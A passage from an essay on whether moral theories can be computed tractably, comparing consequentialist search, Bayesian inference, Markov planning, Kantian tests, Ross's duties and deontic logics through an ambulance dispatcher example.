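The expression in brackets quickly approaches the constant *e*, about 2.718, so the dispatcher has about 2.7 times as many plans as there are ways to order all the calls.

| Calls | Sets of calls | Plans, counting order | Time for all the plans at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | 64 billionths of a second |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9.9 million | about 10 milliseconds |
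| 15 | 32,767 | about 3.6 trillion | about an hour |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion | about 210 years |

At this speed, a machine can check every plan for thirteen calls in 17 seconds, but fourteen calls take four minutes, which misses a one-minute deadline. Stenseke points out that even this version makes the agent's task easier, because she can't repeat an act and her situation stays the same while she computes. In a real dispatch centre, new calls would come in during the hour the machine needs for fifteen calls.

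### Is there a quicker way than checking every plan?

That depends on what the agent knows about how the predictor's numbers are related. If she knows nothing, she has to check every plan, because any plan she skips might be the best. This argument doesn't need the unproved assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast general method. But it assumes a very strange world, in which learning that it is good to treat the man and then the child gives no hint about whether it is good to treat the man, then the child, then the woman on the kitchen floor.

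Stenseke also classes the search for the best combination as NP-hard, by comparing it with the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. In a much simpler case, each call takes a known number of minutes and has a known value, the values add up, and the shift lasts 480 minutes. The order of the calls makes no difference, and no patient's treatment affects another's. Finding the most valuable set of calls that fits into the shift is still NP-hard, because all the calls must share the same limited time.

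Yet a dispatcher with a computer could solve this problem at once. She draws up a table with a row for each call and a column for each whole minute up to 480. Each entry records the most value she can get in that many minutes from the calls up to that row. To fill in an entry, she compares the best result without that row's call to the best result with it, using results already in the row above. For twenty calls, she fills in 9,600 entries instead of checking more than a million possible sets of calls.

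The problem still counts as NP-hard because computer scientists measure its size by the number of digits needed to write it down. If journey times had twelve decimal places, the description would be only slightly longer, but the table would need a trillion times as many columns. Nobody measures ambulance journeys that precisely, so we can infer very little about the dispatcher's difficulties from the fact that the problem is NP-hard.

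Reynolds's *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005) seems to be the first attempt to classify moral theories by how much computing they take, with the eventual aim of building working systems. Reynolds defined a condition that an agent has to satisfy under each of hedonism, consequentialism and "deontologism", and analysed how long this takes. Hedonism was the least complex, and the other two were in equivalent classes. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Reynolds found that both take exponential time in the worst case, meaning that each addition to the problem multiplies the work, though Lindner and colleagues later found a large difference between them. Such results depend on how the analyst turns a theory into a problem with definite inputs and outputs. In Stenseke's own analysis, the same consequentialist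 theory is easy to compute if an agent chooses one act and intractable if she chooses a combination.

### Working out what will happen

Without the predictor, the agent has to estimate probabilities for herself. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point stands for an uncertain fact and arrows run from each fact to those that depend on it directly. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no facts about a runaway trolley:

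- whether it is a public holiday
- whether it is raining
- whether at least two operators are working
- whether the operators are stressed
- whether a trolley is running away
- whether someone pulls the lever
- whether the trolley is on course to hit five people
- whether it is on course to hit one person

The holiday affects staffing. The holiday, the rain and staffing all affect stress. Staffing and stress affect the chance of a runaway trolley, which affects whether someone pulls the lever. Whether someone pulls the lever affects who is in danger.

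Stenseke's network lacks direct arrows from the runaway trolley to the two possible collisions. As a result, if nobody touches the lever, the five people in the network are in equal danger whether or not a trolley is loose. Adding the two arrows fixes this.

The diagram greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. A complete table for eight yes-or-no facts needs 255, because there are 256 combinations and the last probability follows from the rest. The repaired network needs only 26, because each fact needs one probability for each combination of the facts that point to it.

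Calculating answers from the network can take much longer than writing the network down. Suppose the agent wants to know how likely a collision with the five people is on a public holiday. Six other facts remain unknown, so the most direct method is to work out the probability of each of their 64 combinations and add the results. Each further unknown fact doubles the number of combinations, so forty unknown facts give about a trillion.

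If she is deciding whether to pull the lever herself, she also has to fix the lever's position in the calculation and ignore the arrow leading into it. Her own decision to pull the lever, unlike seeing a stranger pull it, is not evidence that a trolley is loose. The rest of the calculation is of the same kind.

Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that calculating such probabilities exactly is NP-hard in general. To see why, suppose that thirty paramedics each toss a coin to decide whether to work tonight, and their manager has a long list of requirements such as "Ann works, or Ben works, or Carol stays at home". A Bayesian network can represent the coins, the requirements, and whether the coins satisfy all the requirements together. The probability that they do is above zero if and only if some rota satisfies the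 whole list. So a fast method for finding exact probabilities in every network would also quickly solve every puzzle of this type, and solving these puzzles is a standard NP-hard problem.

The exact probability gives the manager more information than she needs. If she multiplies it by 2³⁰, the number of ways the coins can fall, she gets the number of acceptable rotas. Counting all the solutions to a puzzle is generally thought to be harder than finding one, and Stenseke notes that exact inference is as hard as the hardest counting problems of this kind.

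A compact network doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994), Shimony studied the related task of finding the most probable combination of facts, as a doctor might when looking for the most likely explanation of a set of symptoms. This task is NP-hard even if the description of the network grows only in proportion to the number of facts, and even under several restrictions on the shape of the diagram. Approximating the probabilities doesn't make the general problem tractable either.

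But some arrangements of facts require much less computing. If the facts form a chain, with each depending only on the one before, the agent can work through them in order and forget each one once she has used it. Forty yes-or-no facts in a chain take about 160 steps instead of a trillion.

A diagram's treewidth measures roughly how far it is from this ideal of a tree, which has only one path between any two points. For *n* yes-or-no facts and a treewidth of *w*, a standard method takes about *n* × 2^(*w* + 1) steps. The repaired trolley network has a treewidth of 3, so the method takes around 128 steps. For a hundred facts with the same treewidth, it takes around 1,600. At a treewidth of 40, it would take about two trillion steps per fact.

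Whether a moral choice has a small treewidth depends on how many consequences the agent includes. Four callers who live in different parts of town and have never met form four small networks, joined only through the ambulance and the hospital. If the dispatcher also includes the drivers who pull over, the people they delay and the children those people conceive, almost everything becomes connected to almost everything else. She can leave out arrows until the calculation is manageable, but Stenseke warns that the simplified network may misrepresent what causes what.

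### Planning without seeing everything

A network gives the dispatcher probabilities for one decision, but over a shift she acts, hears what happened and acts again. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available acts, the probability that each act will lead from one state to another, and a reward for each change of state. What happens next depends only on the present state and the act. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

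If she can always see which state she is in, and the model lists the states one by one, finding the best option is tractable. For a shift of fixed length, she can start with the last decision, find the best act in every state, and then work back to the present, using the values she has already calculated. Stenseke's claim that finite problems of this sort are generally intractable is too strong for this case.

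However, the list of states may be far too long. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a town make about a billion states. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013) examines how hard it is to find or test a small plan when the model describes the facts compactly, without listing every state. The dispatcher can check a route with a pencil only because she knows the travel times. When events are uncertain, she has to add up the probabilities of all the ways the night could go, so even checking a plan may be intractable.

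The problems Goldsmith and colleagues studied range in difficulty from NP to PSPACE. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions are quick to check. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in that class, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

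Planning can be this hard even when nothing is uncertain. Stenseke cites results by Bylander from the 1990s showing that many ordinary planning tasks are PSPACE-complete. One reason is that the shortest plan may be extremely long if the agent can repeat acts. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one, twenty discs take at least 1,048,575 moves. A person who made one move an hour would need about 120 years to finish, even if they could predict the effect of every move.

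The dispatcher is in a worse position because she can't see the state of the world and only hears reports about it. The model for her situation, a partially observable Markov decision process, adds the reports she might receive and how likely each one is in each state. She assigns a probability to every state and updates these probabilities after each report. Acts can then have value for what they reveal. Asking the father whether his daughter's lips are blue doesn't help her breathe, but his answer may change where the ambulance goes. Under an optimal policy, the dispatcher asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the harm from the delay.

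To find the best option, the agent has to plan for every series of reports it might receive. Suppose there are two possible acts and two possible reports at each step. Each step can then go four ways, so a series of *T* steps can go 4^*T* ways. A machine that checks a billion series a second can get through all the fifteen-step series in about a second, but twenty steps take 18 minutes and thirty take more than 36 years. The machine doesn't need much memory, because it can follow one series to the end, add the result to a running total and then start the next.

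Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the agent can't fully observe its situation. So hardly anyone expects to find a general method whose computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that if the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no general method can solve it. Suppose an agent who acts without any reports wants to know whether some plan gives a better than 90 per cent chance of eventually reaching a goal. She could test all the plans with one step, then all those with two, and so on. She will find a good enough plan if one exists, but otherwise the search will go on for ever, and no method can recognise every such case.

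This result bears on Moore's definition of duty, which sets no limit on how far ahead effects count. Even if the world had only a modest number of states and the dispatcher knew all the probabilities, she could have no general method for finding the best policy over an infinite future. The result doesn't apply if she plans only until the end of her shift. It is also less damaging if each later step counts for slightly less than the one before, because the distant future then adds so little that she can get as close to the best value as she likes by planning far enough ahead. This may still take an enormous amount of computing. Many utilitarians reject such discounting because they think a person's welfare doesn't count for less just because the person lives later.

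Another of Stenseke's problems is the "restless" version of the multi-armed bandit. In the basic problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide her turns between the machine that has paid best so far and machines she knows less about. In the restless version, the machines' payouts keep changing even when she isn't playing them. Stenseke compares this to a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where the children nobody is watching get into mischief. The conditions of the dispatcher's callers can likewise improve or worsen while they wait.

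In a restless bandit problem, an agent can attend to only a few things at a time, and each choice changes what she will face next. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that finding the best policy for such problems is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even when the things change in completely predictable ways, so better forecasts would not make the general problem tractable.

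### Small and well-structured cases

Stenseke concludes from such results that perfect moral machines are impossible, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast general method. This is reasonable for a machine that must quickly find the best option in every situation anyone could describe. But Stenseke acknowledges that intractability may matter little when there are few options, as with the 64 plans for the dispatcher's four callers.

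Larger problems can also be manageable if they have the right structure. Checking every plan for the twenty calls would take the machine 210 years, but it can rule out many plans early if each patient's benefit depends on when the ambulance arrives and the total is the sum of the benefits. The benefit the ambulance can still provide then depends only on which calls it has served, where it is and what time it is. If two plans serve the same calls and bring the ambulance to the same house at the same minute, they allow the same further benefit, so the machine can drop whichever has done less good so far.

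A twelve-hour shift with twenty calls has at most about 15 billion combinations of calls served, location and minute. Each combination has up to twenty possible next calls, so the shortcut takes at most about 300 billion steps, or five minutes at a billion steps a second. It finds exactly the same best plan as the 210-year search.

The machine could use this method to plan tomorrow's routine journeys, but five minutes is too long for the man with chest pain. Each extra call still roughly doubles the work, so forty calls would take about 40 years. The method also requires the dispatcher to be able to describe everything that matters without recording the whole history of the shift. If fairness depends on how many times she has passed over each caller, for example, the machine has to keep track of that too, and the number of combinations rises steeply.

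An agent can sometimes find the best of infinitely many options without comparing them one by one. For example, an ambulance could wait at any of the infinitely many points along a straight ten-kilometre road. If the aim is to make its longest possible drive as short as possible, the best point is the middle, because the longest drive gets steadily longer as the waiting point moves from there towards either end.

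Repetition can also provide structure. Stenseke and Balkenius tested three simple programs in a simulated world with ten situations, each offering several acts. Every act had a random whole-number value between −40 and +40, and the programs started without these values. The first program tried every act in a situation, then compared all the recorded values each time the situation came up again. The second repeated any act that had turned out well enough. The third searched like the first, but once it found the best act, it stored a rule to use it whenever the situation returned.

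Over 300 decisions, the first and third programs both came to choose the best acts, but the third used a twentieth as much computing as the first. The second was also much faster than the first, but it settled for acts that were good enough.

Choosing the best act was much easier in the simulated world than it would be in a dispatch centre. The programs chose single acts, so the number of options never grew through combining or ordering them, and the same ten situations recurred unchanged. The programs also learned what each act was worth by carrying it out, including acts worth as little as −40, whereas a dispatcher can't send an ambulance to the wrong patient to learn how bad the result would be.

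## Do moral rules and duties avoid the problem?

A dispatcher who follows a rule against lying doesn't need to learn by trial what each lie would lead to. She checks whether she believes what she is about to say, and if she doesn't, she says something else. She doesn't predict the consequences or compare the sentence with everything else she could say.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), our categorical obligations, which hold whatever the consequences, usually forbid actions rather than require them. One forbids holding a baby's head under water, but on some versions of deontology, only people with a special relationship to a baby lying face down in a puddle have a categorical obligation to rescue it. Prohibitions are easy to obey together, since a sleeping person obeys all of them. They are also easy to check, because an agent with four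 options and fifty prohibitions has at most 200 questions to answer.

Two other features of deontology reduce the work. Most deontologists think each agent should obey a norm herself, even if breaking it would lead other people to break it less often. So the dispatcher doesn't have to predict how many lies her colleagues will tell. Deontologists also typically permit people to do less good than they could. An agent who may choose any act that breaks no rule can stop at the first one she finds, instead of comparing every act to find the best.

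### Checking a plan against a principle

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that duties need less computing. It examines how hard it is for a computer to check whether a finished plan, a list of acts in order, is permissible under each of six principles. The paper applies the principles to two cases. In one, a bystander can pull a lever so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

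| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking | Pull the lever? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | no act in it is bad in itself | linear time | yes | no |
| Utilitarian | no reachable outcome is better | PSPACE-complete | yes | yes |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its acts would not prevent any resulting harm | co-NP-complete | no | no |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan would prevent any resulting harm | PSPACE-complete | no | no |
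| No harm as a means | no resulting harm helps to achieve the goal | co-NP-complete | yes | no |
| Double effect | its acts are not bad in themselves, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means, and the result is good overall | co-NP-complete | yes | no |

Linear time means the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan. Co-NP, the counterpart of NP, contains the yes-or-no problems in which a "no" is quick to check. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and computer scientists don't expect to find a fast general method for them. Stenseke and Balkenius report that Lindner and colleagues, in a longer version published in 2020, distinguished deontology about acts from deontology about goals and found that both take linear time.

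The deontological check is fast because the program reads only one number for each act. A plan with twenty acts passes if none of its twenty numbers is negative.

The utilitarian check is slow even for a plan with a single act. To prove this, Lindner and colleagues took an arbitrary planning puzzle and added two acts. The first produces one unit of good at any time. The second produces another unit, but only after the agent has solved the puzzle. A plan with only the first act is permissible exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Judging that plan is therefore at least as hard as determining whether the puzzle has a solution, which is PSPACE-complete.

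Harm avoidance is hard to check because acts can undo each other. Suppose a patient has dangerously low blood pressure, and a crew gives her one drug that raises it and another that lowers it, so that it ends up as low as before. Her blood pressure would still be dangerously low if the crew left out both drugs or only the first. Leaving out only the second would avoid the harm, which shows that the plan caused an avoidable harm. A plan with twenty acts has 1,048,575 shortened versions, and any one of them might be the one that avoids the harm. The problem belongs to co-NP because a program can quickly check such a version once somebody points it out.

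Asimov's first law also covers inaction. In the table, this raises the difficulty from co-NP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same as for utilitarianism, because the program must now consider every plan the robot could have followed instead. A duty to prevent harm is therefore as hard to check as a duty to produce the best outcome, even though it doesn't require adding up benefits. Only some duties ignore the alternatives, and those are the ones that are easier to check in this model.

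Lindner and colleagues also gave their program a complete description of the starting state, the single result of each act in each state of the world, and the times of outside events, such as the trolley moving forward. They assigned a moral value to each act and each fact as well. Under the deontological principle, pulling the lever is permissible because they gave it a value of 0, and pushing the man is impermissible because they gave it −1. If they had given pulling the lever −1 too, the program would have classified it as impermissible in the same number of steps.

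The dispatcher would still have to find that number. With the elderly woman, she had trouble deciding whether "help is on its way" was a promise or a reassurance, but in this model somebody settles such questions before the program starts. Reynolds found no such difference between the two theories, and some of the disagreement may come from what each analysis leaves the agent to work out.

### Testing a rule by imagining that everyone follows it

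Kant's categorical imperative offers a way to work out whether an act is permissible. The agent asks whether she could will everyone to follow her maxim, the rule she would be acting on. This looks like a procedure a machine could follow. The philosopher Thomas Powers made the case for it in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006, reprinted 2011), where he wrote that theories like Kant's "offer a computational structure for judgment".

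Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways in which the test might work. In the simplest, mere consistency, the machine deduces what it should do from the facts and its rules. Suppose the dispatcher's maxim is "When I have no vehicle free, I will tell the caller that one is coming, to keep her calm." This maxim contains no contradiction until she adds that callers would find out what dispatchers do and stop believing them, and that an assurance nobody believes calms nobody. Powers warned in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that a consistency test may be vacuous because it would forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. To forbid maxims whose contradictions are less obvious, the machine needs information about how people would react.

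This test requires less knowledge than consequentialism does, however. The dispatcher imagines a world in which everyone follows the practice and asks what would typically happen there. She doesn't have to trace the effects of this lie to this caller into the twenty-second century. People have a lot of reliable knowledge about what lying typically does, just as they know that July is warmer than January even if they can't forecast the weather on a particular day.

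Powers's second reading uses commonsense reasoning, which computer scientists call non-monotonic. In this kind of reasoning, unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact often overturns a conclusion that was reasonable without it. For example, the dispatcher may conclude that it is wrong to say a vehicle is coming when there isn't one, and then learn that the caller is a colleague testing the line who expects the usual script. To be certain of a conclusion, an agent would have to know that no undiscovered fact would overturn it.

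On the third reading, moral deliberation works like belief revision. The agent adds the new maxim to those she already accepts and, if they conflict, works out which to give up. If she accepts thirty maxims and might have to give up any combination of them, there are more than a billion possibilities. She may not have to check them all, but she needs some way to decide which maxims matter least to her.

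All three readings assume that the agent has already stated her maxim, but she can describe any act in many ways. The dispatcher could include the caller's age, whether the caller is alone, how long the delay will be and whether it is raining. If she can include or omit each of twenty details, she has 1,048,576 maxims to choose from. A maxim that is detailed enough applies to almost nobody else, so it would be harmless if everyone followed it. Kant answers that the maxim has to be the one she is really acting on, which narrows the choice to one if she is honest and knows her own reasons.

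A single test also has too few outcomes, because a maxim can only pass or fail, while an act can be required, forbidden or merely permitted. Onora O'Neill proposed in *Acting on Principle* that the agent should also test the contrary maxim. If "I will help people in need" passes and "I will never help people in need" fails, then helping is a duty. This only doubles the number of tests, but each one still requires the agent to imagine a world in which everyone acts on the maxim.

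### Other people's preferences

The Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like others to treat them, is easier to analyse. Stenseke calculated how much work two versions require. In the first, the dispatcher considers only her own preferences and checks each possible act against each one. With four acts and twenty preferences, that makes 80 checks. But this version gives silly results, such as that a judge who wouldn't like to go to prison should not send anyone there. In the second, she considers the preferences of everyone the act affects. If that is 500 people with twenty preferences each, she needs 40,000 checks. A computer can do these in a fraction of a millisecond, but it doesn't have the 10,000 preferences, and asking 500 people would take days.

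Kant also stated his principle in a second form, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means. Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen formalised it in 2018. According to Lindner's summary in *Felix Lindner Publications*, they interpreted the principle in terms of how an act causally affects people. In their stricter versions, the program considers direct effects on the agent or on others. In the widest version, it looks for the act that treats the most people as ends, which is the sort of maximising that duties were supposed to avoid. They acknowledged that their method can't handle one of Kant's own examples satisfactorily.

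Under some moral theories, the right rule is the one that would be best for everyone if everyone followed it. Finding that rule is much harder, because what is best for each person depends on what the others do. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Every game with finitely many players and options has at least one if players may choose at random. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that finding the one with the highest total benefit to the players is NP-hard.

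The problem is easier if everyone can see a shared signal, as drivers see traffic lights. Each driver does best to obey the lights as long as the others do, and fast methods can find an arrangement of this kind. But Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed in 2008 that finding the best such arrangement is NP-hard for many games with a large number of players. A dispatcher who found the best rule would also have to persuade everyone else to follow it. Kant's own test avoids this difficulty, since a rule passes as long as it could hold for everyone.

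### Helping and not harming

The dispatcher has a positive duty to get the elderly woman an ambulance, and doing nothing doesn't fulfil it. To keep her colleague's promise, the dispatcher has to predict whether an ambulance will reach the woman tonight, and whether it will arrive soon enough to count as the promised help. Duties to rescue people require similar predictions. A duty to send help to whoever needs it most also requires comparing everyone who needs help.

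Deontologists can reduce this burden. Kant thought that the duty to help others leaves people free to choose whom to help and when. Someone who gives to charity twice a year may have done enough, even without ranking the charities. But a dispatcher on duty doesn't have this freedom, because the job is to decide who gets help first.

Following a rule against harming people also requires prediction. Stenseke notes that "do not harm others" is fairly simple for a self-driving car, because it mostly means avoiding collisions, while a robot in a classroom could hurt children in an unlimited number of ways. Either machine could obey the rule most safely by doing nothing, but then it would be useless.

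The predictions have to cover more than whether someone gets hurt. Some deontologists hold that the strict prohibition applies only to causing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several things they distinguish from this: failing to prevent a death, removing a defence one had provided, helping someone else to kill, redirecting an existing threat, and speeding up a death that was about to happen anyway. On this view, a climber may cut the rope to a companion who is falling to his death and pulling her down with him. To know that he would die whatever she did, she has to predict within a few seconds what would happen if she left the rope alone.

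The small effects that led Lenman to reject consequentialism can also be a problem for deontologists. In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen pointed out that an ordinary car journey changes the timing of so many events that it will almost certainly cause some people to die sooner than they otherwise would, and save others. A consequentialist can treat these harms and benefits as cancelling out in expectation, but for someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, the harms count for more. MacAskill and Mogensen argued that such a person seems to have a strong reason to do as little as possible.

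Deontologists can answer that most of these deaths result from other people's free choices, so the driver doesn't cause them in the sense that matters. This answer works better for murders in the next century than for a pedestrian who dies in an accident because the driver held up traffic. They can also say that, given what the driver knows, the journey doesn't make any particular person's death more likely. On that view, her duty depends on the risk she knowingly imposes on each person, so she needs much less information to follow it than she would if every actual effect counted.

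An intention-based theory requires even less. In one version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the strict prohibition covers only evils that someone intends, as an end or as a means. Someone can predict, risk or even cause a death without intending it. The dispatcher usually knows her own intentions, so she can quickly tell that she doesn't intend to kill the caller she passes over. But she still has to work out the consequences to decide whether to pass him over, because in this version good consequences may justify harms she only foresees.

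### When two duties conflict

The dispatcher has a duty to keep the promise and a duty to save the man with chest pain, and she can't fulfil both. W. D. Ross gave the best-known account of such conflicts in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed prima facie duties, meaning considerations that make an act a duty unless something more important opposes them. These duties are keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not harming people. For Ross, an agent's actual duty is the act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

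Ross gave no formula for finding this balance and didn't think one existed. No fixed ranking of the seven duties works, though one would need only 21 pairwise comparisons. Helping someone with a broken leg outweighs a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but doing a stranger a small favour does not outweigh a promise to look after a dying man's children. The agent therefore also has to consider how serious each duty is. If it grades each of the seven on a ten-point scale, an option can have any of ten million combinations of grades, and somebody has to judge how they compare.

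Usually only a few of the seven duties apply to one choice. The dispatcher mainly has to weigh a promise against a life, and most people would say at once that the man should get the vehicle. Ross thought that such judgements about particular cases are only probable opinions, although people recognise the general duties with certainty.

One reason Ross gave for this uncertainty is that any act affects many people in ways nobody can trace. Since doing good and not harming people are both on his list of duties, these effects all count. A full evaluation on his theory therefore requires everything a utilitarian needs to know about consequences, plus the history of promises, favours and past wrongs. An agent who follows his theory may still find many decisions easier.

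### How sure does an agent have to be?

Even an agent who follows an absolute prohibition, which seems to require no weighing, often can't be certain whether an act would violate it. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, describes a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden, but killing someone who is trying to murder ten people is permissible, and you can't be sure whether the skier is innocent.

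If the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance that the skier is innocent, you may never shoot anyone in defence of others, because there is always some chance. So the absolutist needs a threshold. Suppose you may shoot if you are more than 95 per cent certain that the skier is a murderer. Now suppose there are two skiers on two mountains, each threatening a different group of ten, and you are 96 per cent certain about each. The threshold permits you to shoot each of them. But if the two cases are independent, the chance that both are murderers is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent, so a plan to shoot both falls below the threshold even though each shooting meets it.

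The gap widens with more acts. If an agent is 96 per cent certain each time, ten such acts have about a 66 per cent chance of involving no innocent victim, and seventeen have slightly less than an even chance. To stay above 95 per cent over a thousand acts, the agent would have to be about 99.995 per cent certain each time. A police marksman who applied the threshold to a whole career would need to know on the first day how many such decisions the career would involve.

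Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that Jackson and Smith were wrong to add together risks to different people. Deontologists think the duty not to kill is owed to each person separately. Each skier faces a 4 per cent chance of being killed while innocent, and shooting the other one doesn't change that, so nobody faces the combined 8 per cent risk. The threshold should therefore apply to one person at a time, and the agent should combine the probabilities only when several acts endanger the same person.

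This is a good reply, and it is convenient for an agent with little time because she can consider each person without reviewing everything else she plans to do. But it has an awkward result when many people each face a tiny risk. If a factory's fumes give each of a million people a one in 10,000 chance of dying, the factory passes the test for each person but will probably kill about a hundred of them. A deontologist who objects to the factory needs another part of the theory to take the total number of deaths into account.

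An absolutist could instead point out that two acts that are permissible individually are often impermissible as a pair. For example, you may promise your only spare ticket to Ann or to Ben, but not to both. But there the first promise makes the second wrong, whereas shooting the first skier gives you no new evidence about the second, who is still 96 per cent likely to be a murderer. If the rule lets you shoot them one after the other, it is hard to see what it achieves by forbidding you to plan to shoot both.

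The inconsistency disappears if the deontologist gives a violation a large but finite weight and multiplies it by its probability. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as 200 times worse than failing to save one. A 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person then counts as 8, which is less than the ten lives saved, so you may shoot. For two skiers both numbers double, and the verdict stays the same. But the prohibition is no longer absolute, since on these figures you may shoot someone you know to be innocent to save 201 people. The agent also has to estimate probabilities and add up lives, as the consequentialist does.

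### Obligations in formal logic

Before a machine can apply duties to the facts, someone has to write the duties in a language it can process. Deontic logic, which G. H. von Wright introduced in 1951, adds symbols for obligation and permission to ordinary logic. One of its standard principles is O(A → B) → (OA → OB), where O means "it is obligatory that". This means that if it is obligatory that B is true if A is true, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory too.

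How much computing such a logic takes depends on the question. In the usual versions, an act is obligatory if the agent does it in every possible situation that meets the ideal. Given a description of all the relevant situations, a program can check a statement about duties in time proportional to the size of the description. Checking whether a rulebook is consistent is much harder, because the program has to determine whether any possible set of situations would satisfy all the rules. This problem is PSPACE-complete for standard deontic logic, and it can take exponential time if the rules also mention what everyone knows that everyone else knows. Schwarzentruber and Semmling showed in 2014 that the problem is undecidable for part of a logic that describes what agents and groups bring about.

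Some logicians doubt that commands belong in this kind of logic, because "send the ambulance" is neither true nor false. Input/output logic avoids the difficulty by treating a norm as a fact, such as "a dispatcher has promised help", paired with what that fact makes obligatory, such as "a vehicle goes". The program takes in facts and outputs obligations. Sun and Robaldo (2017) found that this is still computationally hard, with problems that range from NP-hard or co-NP-hard to a level above both.

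One difficulty is that a norm's condition can be a complicated statement. To check whether the facts satisfy it, the program may have to solve a puzzle like the manager's rota for thirty paramedics. The hardest problems in Sun and Robaldo's range have the form "Is there a choice that works whatever else is the case?" Even a machine that could solve every NP problem instantly would probably have no fast general method for these.

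Governatori and colleagues (2013) found a tractable deontic logic. It uses defeasible rules, which apply unless a stronger rule defeats them. For example, a rule might require the dispatcher to send a vehicle she has promised, unless a stronger rule requires her to keep it back for a cardiac arrest. The logic also distinguishes what a rule explicitly permits from what is permitted because no rule forbids it.

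The logic is fast because its statements are very simple. A rule can contain basic facts, obligations and permissions, and their negations, but a single rule can't cover every caller, so the programmer has to write a separate one for each. Someone also has to specify which rules are stronger. A dispatch centre could work within these limits, since its instructions are mostly of the form "if this, do that, unless". But the logic doesn't help anyone choose the order of priority, and Ross thought no formula could supply it.

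### Who pays for a cheap rule?

Stenseke concluded from results like these that deontology is often no simpler computationally than its rivals. If a machine can go straight to the stored rule it needs, such as "do Y in situation X", looking it up takes the same short time however many rules there are. But the machine has to recognise that it is in situation X, and Y has to be the right response every time X occurs. According to Stenseke, somebody has to secure these conditions through learning, reasoning or collecting moral knowledge, and that work is done outside the lookup.

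That work can be large. If thirty yes-or-no facts might matter to a call, there are about a billion possible calls. A rule that ranks chest pain above a suspected hip fracture mentions only two of these facts, so it covers about 268 million calls. This breadth makes the rule useful but also hard to justify, because someone needs good grounds for thinking that the other 28 facts never change the answer, or change it too rarely to matter.

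In the simulation by Stenseke and Balkenius, the program that stored rules first had to learn them. Like the other two programs, it needed about a hundred decisions before its results began to settle, and some of those decisions were bad. Stenseke and Balkenius left open whether there is any reasonable way to compare what it takes to learn to act well with what it takes to work out what to do each time.

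For a rule like the one on the dispatcher's card, Stenseke is right that somebody did the work earlier. But doing it earlier still saves time. Suppose a group of doctors spends 2,000 hours writing the card, and dispatchers use it for 500,000 calls. That is about 14 seconds of the doctors' work per call, and none of it delays an ambulance. A consequentialist could use the card as a decision procedure for the same reason. But dispatchers who always follow the card may never find out that a different card would have saved more people.

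People often do the hard work of interpreting a law after someone has acted. Stenseke observes that legislators sometimes make laws vague on purpose, so that judges can interpret them as new cases arise. A driver can obey a law against careless driving without much thought, because lawyers and judges will spend months on the few cases where it isn't clear what "careless" means. The dispatcher can rely on something similar if her employer reviews difficult calls afterwards. The review may improve the rule for later calls, but it comes too late to help the caller whose case was unclear.

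Stenseke's claim fits less well with duties that don't get their authority from results. If lying is wrong because it treats the listener as a tool, we can establish this without recording the consequences of thousands of lies. A child can understand the reason in a few minutes. Most of the work of justifying such a duty is arguing about its limits, and more data or computing would do little to reduce that work. In 1797 Kant argued that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was right.

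## Would a much more powerful computer solve the problem?

A faster computer might help someone who already knows what she values but has no time to find out which option serves it, though it would not settle whether one may lie to a murderer. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) argued in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that people are often in her position. Someone who wants her empty cup recycled may not know what material it is or where the contents of each bin end up, so she may throw it in the wrong one and fall short of her own standard. A shopper who wants free-range eggs may rely on the picture on the box.

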